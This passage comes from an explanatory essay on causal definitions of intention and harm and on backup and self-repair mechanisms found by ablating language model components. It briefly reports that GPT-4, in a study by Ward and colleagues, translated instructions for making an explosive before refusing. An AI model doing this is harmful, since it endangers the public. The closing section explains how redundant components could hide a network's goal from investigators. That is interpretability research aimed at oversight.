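A definition based on minimal sets can still miss an intended outcome if guaranteeing another outcome also guarantees it. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting good grades. The accomplishment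 and the job then form a separate minimal set, so she also counts as intending to get the job. The same calculation applies to the 2024 definition.

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test for when we don't know an agent's utility. If we guarantee an outcome and the agent changes what it does, the outcome counts as intended. They told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it stopped trying once the user had said the word. But it also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive, or that the new wording may have changed its goals. The assassin with the fee, who fires whether or not we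 guarantee the death, would not count as intending it under this test.

### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, is also a but-for test. An event harms someone, on this account, if she would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley gave a counterexample in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

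Bradley also objected that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the concept of harm. In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to rescue the concept with causal models.

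Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparison but make it with a default action. Given what the agent did and how it turned out, the harm is the sum, over every outcome y\* that the default action might have had instead, of

Pr(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(actual outcome)).

The benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. If Batman's default is to keep his clubs, keeping them does not harm Robin.

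They illustrate the measure with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. A second treatment also has an 80% survival rate, but it cures 80% and kills 20%, and half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. An algorithm that only maximises survival ranks the treatments equally, while one that gives extra weight to harm ranks the first higher.

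This measure still fails under preemption. If Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, the measured harm is 0. Richens and colleagues therefore let the modeller count only some causal paths and hold everything off those paths at its actual value. Eve didn't actually rob Bob, so if the path through her decision is excluded, she also doesn't rob him in the counterfactual where Alice doesn't. Bob then keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1.

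Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition directly, and replace the default action with a default level of utility. An act harms someone if:

- H1: The outcome is worse for her than the default.
- H2: The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if it also meets a third condition:

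- H3: The alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

For Batman, we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. Without the heart attack he then lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

### One crash, two accounts

Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It would hit the other car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a mild injury. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. Let C be the stationary car, F steering into the fence, FH hitting the fence and CH hitting the car:

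- C = 1
- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = C ∧ ¬FH

In the actual case, FH = 1 and CH = 0, so Bob's utility is 0.5. If we set F to 0, he hits the other car and his utility is 0. If we set F to 0 and also hold CH at its actual value of 0, he hits nothing and his utility is 1. The verdicts depend on whether we compare 0.5 with 0 or with 1.

| Account | What the modeller chooses | Verdict on steering into the fence |
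|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Default is not steering; count every path | Harm is max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Same default; exclude the path through CH | Harm is max(0, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility is 1 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility is 0.5 or less | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues think the manufacturer could admit harming Bob but argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse. Bob might answer that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved round the obstacle. If alerting him is added as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute, and say their analysis only shows where the two sides disagree.

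Richens and colleagues use the same equations for two other stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing his $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly before Eve can torture him to death. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob by stealing from him, but some philosophers deny that she harms him by shooting him. Each story has the same equations and ranks the outcomes in the same order, so an account that accepts both verdicts must use the paths or the default to distinguish the two cases.

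### Choices that the definitions leave open

The dispute over overdetermination also affects what counts as harm. Suppose a fisherman loses his livelihood because two companies pollute the river, and each dumps enough to kill the fish alone. If the causal account of harm uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two companies together harm him, but neither does individually. With the updated definition, each company harms him. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their paper applies unchanged to other definitions of causation, but the verdicts can still differ.

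Richens and colleagues' measure is 0 for each company, whichever causal paths we count. Excluding a path can remove the effect of a backup that responds to the act, as Eve responds to Alice, but neither company's dumping responds to the other's.

Normality enters the causal account through the default utility. According to Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in parts of Europe where waiters don't expect one. This case has the same equations as the golf clubs example. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may really disagree about the default. The flexibility is plausible for tips and euthanasia, but if custom always set the default, an employer who always pays late would do no harm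 by paying late again. The default must therefore sometimes come from what people owe each other.

Richens and colleagues also choose the default to suit the question. They suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a drug, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligence. Beckers and colleagues object that this means an agent who takes the default action can't do any harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the measured harm is 0. Counting the reaction would require changing the default, for example to a placebo. Beckers and colleagues also object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose them.

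Richens and colleagues reply that the causal account sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that it is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether an act caused harm is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, but they expect the models that matter to be small. The main application in *Counterfactual harm* would not be one of these, because it models the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole with doses and symptoms that vary continuously. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The calculation compares each dose with no dose, and because the model contains no backup cause, it does not require choosing between causal paths.

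## Backup causes found inside trained neural networks, 2022 to 2026

Nearly all the backup causes discussed so far come from invented stories. Trained neural networks are a good place to look for real ones, because researchers can disable any part of a network, rerun it on the same input and see what changes.

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. They process the text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP, which processes each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which the model finally turns into a score, or logit, for each possible next word.

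### Disabling a component is a but-for test

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zero, its average output, or its output on a different text, then run the rest of the network with the new value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat ablation as an intervention in a structural causal model. The text is the exogenous variable, the components' outputs are the endogenous variables, and the network's computations are the equations.

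An ablation is therefore a but-for test of whether the model would have given the same answer without the component's normal output. The result is usually a change in a score rather than a yes or no. Researchers know every equation in the network and can run it again, so they don't have to argue about which counterfactuals are true.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, the "name movers", contribute much of the signal for the right name to the output. Another eight are backups, which Wang and colleagues found only by disabling the name movers.

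Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". They removed the name movers, then also froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model.

| Change to the model | Average margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Remove the name movers | 2.29 |
| Remove the name movers and freeze the backups | 2.29 − 0.57 = 1.72 |

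Freezing the backups is the same step as holding Billy's miss fixed in Halpern's modified definition. If the effect is a margin above 2, an arbitrary threshold, and these averages hold for a single sentence, then the margin stays above 2 without the name movers, so they fail the but-for test. It drops below 2 when we also hold the backups at their actual outputs, so the name movers, or some of them, are a cause under the modified definition. This looks like early preemption, except that the backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin before the removal, compared with 1.68 after it.

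Not all eight heads behave like backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used a different kind of ablation and found that three of them mattered about as much with the name movers as without them. Others behaved more like backups. For example, removing the head L10H2 lowered the margin by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after the name movers were removed.

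### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled whole attention layers one at a time. When they disabled layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

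Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla's training didn't use dropout, so its backups must have another explanation. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at one, since the model never encounters an ablation in ordinary use.

They also asked whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produced it in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Under his definitions, the layer that produced the answer seems to be the cause, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is.

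*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million words and word fragments for the model Pythia-1B. It compared how much a head directly adds to the right word's score with how much that score falls when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

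Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the effect came from a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling boosts what remains. No component replaces the missing head here, so this part of self-repair is not a backup cause in the usual sense.

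### Backup or counterweight?

Researchers have found more self-repair in newer models but disagree about what it is. Gong and colleagues studied the attention heads that help eight models besides GPT-2, from six families, continue a repeated sequence. They started with an incomplete account of this mechanism and added the heads that became more important once they disabled the known ones. In all eight models, this improved the account more than adding random heads did. But how much a head's importance grew was only weakly related to how much repair it carried out, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 over twelve tests.

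Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, deny that backups switch on at all. They asked four models released in 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for a statement with the opposite answer.

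Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 other components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of these 68, 52 moved against the signal, and they call these counterweights. In their view, a counterweight opposes the main signal all the time, and an ablation only removes what it was opposing.

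A made-up example shows why a single ablation can't settle the matter. Let X be the main component, which is on (1) or off (0), let R be the one that responds to it, and let Y be the final score:

- Backup: R = 0.7 × (1 − X) and Y = 1 + X + R
- Counterweight: R = −0.7 × X and Y = 1.7 + X + R

| Case | Y with a backup | Y with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| X is on | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1.7 + 1 − 0.7 = 2 |
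| X is off | 1 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1.7 + 0 + 0 = 1.7 |
| X is off, R stays at its actual value | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1.7 + 0 − 0.7 = 1 |

If we leave out R, both models reduce to Y = 1.7 + 0.3X, so they become structural isomorphs, like the assassin and boulder stories. Under the but-for test, X's effect is only 0.3 in both models, although X directly adds 1. Only the first model contains a preempted cause, because R never adds to the score in the second.

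The straight lines are good evidence against sudden switching in the true-or-false task, but that is the only task Ahmad and colleagues studied in the four newer models. On GPT-2 small's task with names, seven of the ten heads they could test also moved against the signal in a straight line. But Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already favoured the right name before anyone removed the name movers, so "counterweight" isn't a perfect description of them either. The four newer models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

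### What single ablations miss

Before most of these measurements were made, Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that interpretability researchers were relying on the counterfactual theory of causation without allowing for its known problems. He cited backup heads and the Hydra effect as real cases of preemption. Ablating one component at a time finds the main cause but not its backup, which has little effect until the main cause is removed.

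When an effect is overdetermined, the method may miss both causes. Mueller imagines two neurons that can each raise a third neuron's activity almost to its maximum on their own. Disabling just one of them barely changes the third neuron's activity, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

He admitted that nobody had yet shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of the same effect usually add up and so remain detectable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, came closer to showing it in GPT-2 small. They identified groups of connections that seemed to work like the "or" in the equation for two rocks that hit simultaneously. Removing one connection from a group had little effect, and the connections in a group came almost entirely from heads with the same function. But a small effect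 could also mean that one connection compensates for the loss of another, which would be preemption.

Mueller's other objection is that dependence is not transitive, as in Hall's story of the boulder and the hiker. He expects failures of transitivity to be common in networks because information has many routes around any one component. So a diagram that links component A to component B, and B to the answer, doesn't show that the answer depends on A.

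Keeping only the components that affect the answer can leave out how the model built up an intermediate step. An earlier study of the small model Pythia-70M had found a component that helps continue a numbered list, but not what fed into it. Mueller traced the causes of that component's activity instead of the causes of the final answer, and found earlier components that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

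### Searching over sets of components

The complete remedy is to disable every possible set of components. With n components there are 2ⁿ sets, which for GPT-2 small's 144 heads is about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Limiting the size of the sets still leaves many to test. To find a backup that matters only when all three name movers are gone, without knowing which heads those are, we would have to try about 17 million sets of four. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already had a good idea of what each group of heads did.

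Gong and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They measure each remaining head's effect with and without that set, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is removed. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 2 + 2 × 141 = 284 runs per text. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

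They also proved that no score based only on measurements of each component in the intact model can always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. But their own method requires knowing the main cause. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which caused similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

Another remedy is to test components in both directions, which Mueller recommends and Chen and colleagues build into existing search methods. As well as removing a component's normal output, we run the model on a text that calls for a different answer and insert the component's output from the original text. If either of two components is enough to produce the original answer, inserting either one's output will have an effect. Testing in both directions takes roughly twice as much computation as removal alone.

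Removing a component and inserting its output can give very different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one name mover, L9H9, lowered the margin by 0.29, while inserting its output raised the margin by 2.58. The head ranked twelfth among the 144 heads by removal and first by insertion. But insertion misses components that work only in combination. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by insertion.

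*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts Halpern's modified definition of actual causation, partly because it avoids known problems with preemption. The paper uses the definition to find which inputs caused a prediction, not which internal components did. Applying it to components would still require searching for the right ones to hold fixed.

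### Looking for a goal inside a network

If either of two components is enough to keep a network pursuing a goal, an investigator who disables them one at a time will see no change in behaviour and may conclude that neither is involved. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a component may have a role even when intervening on it leaves behaviour unchanged, because the behaviour could be overdetermined.

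This is still an inference for goals and decision processes, because none of the experiments described here tested for a goal or for agency. They were about names, facts, true and false statements, and simple patterns in text. Self-repair was also usually incomplete, so a careful measurement might still detect the loss of one component. If disabling a component does change the behaviour, the existence of a backup is no reason to dismiss that result.

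Mueller argues that missing even a few causes matters, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablating one component at a time would then systematically miss those kinds. Nobody knows whether goals are among them. He suggests checking methods of finding causes on small networks built with redundant causes in known places. Tests for goals could be checked the same way, on a network with a known goal and a known backup.
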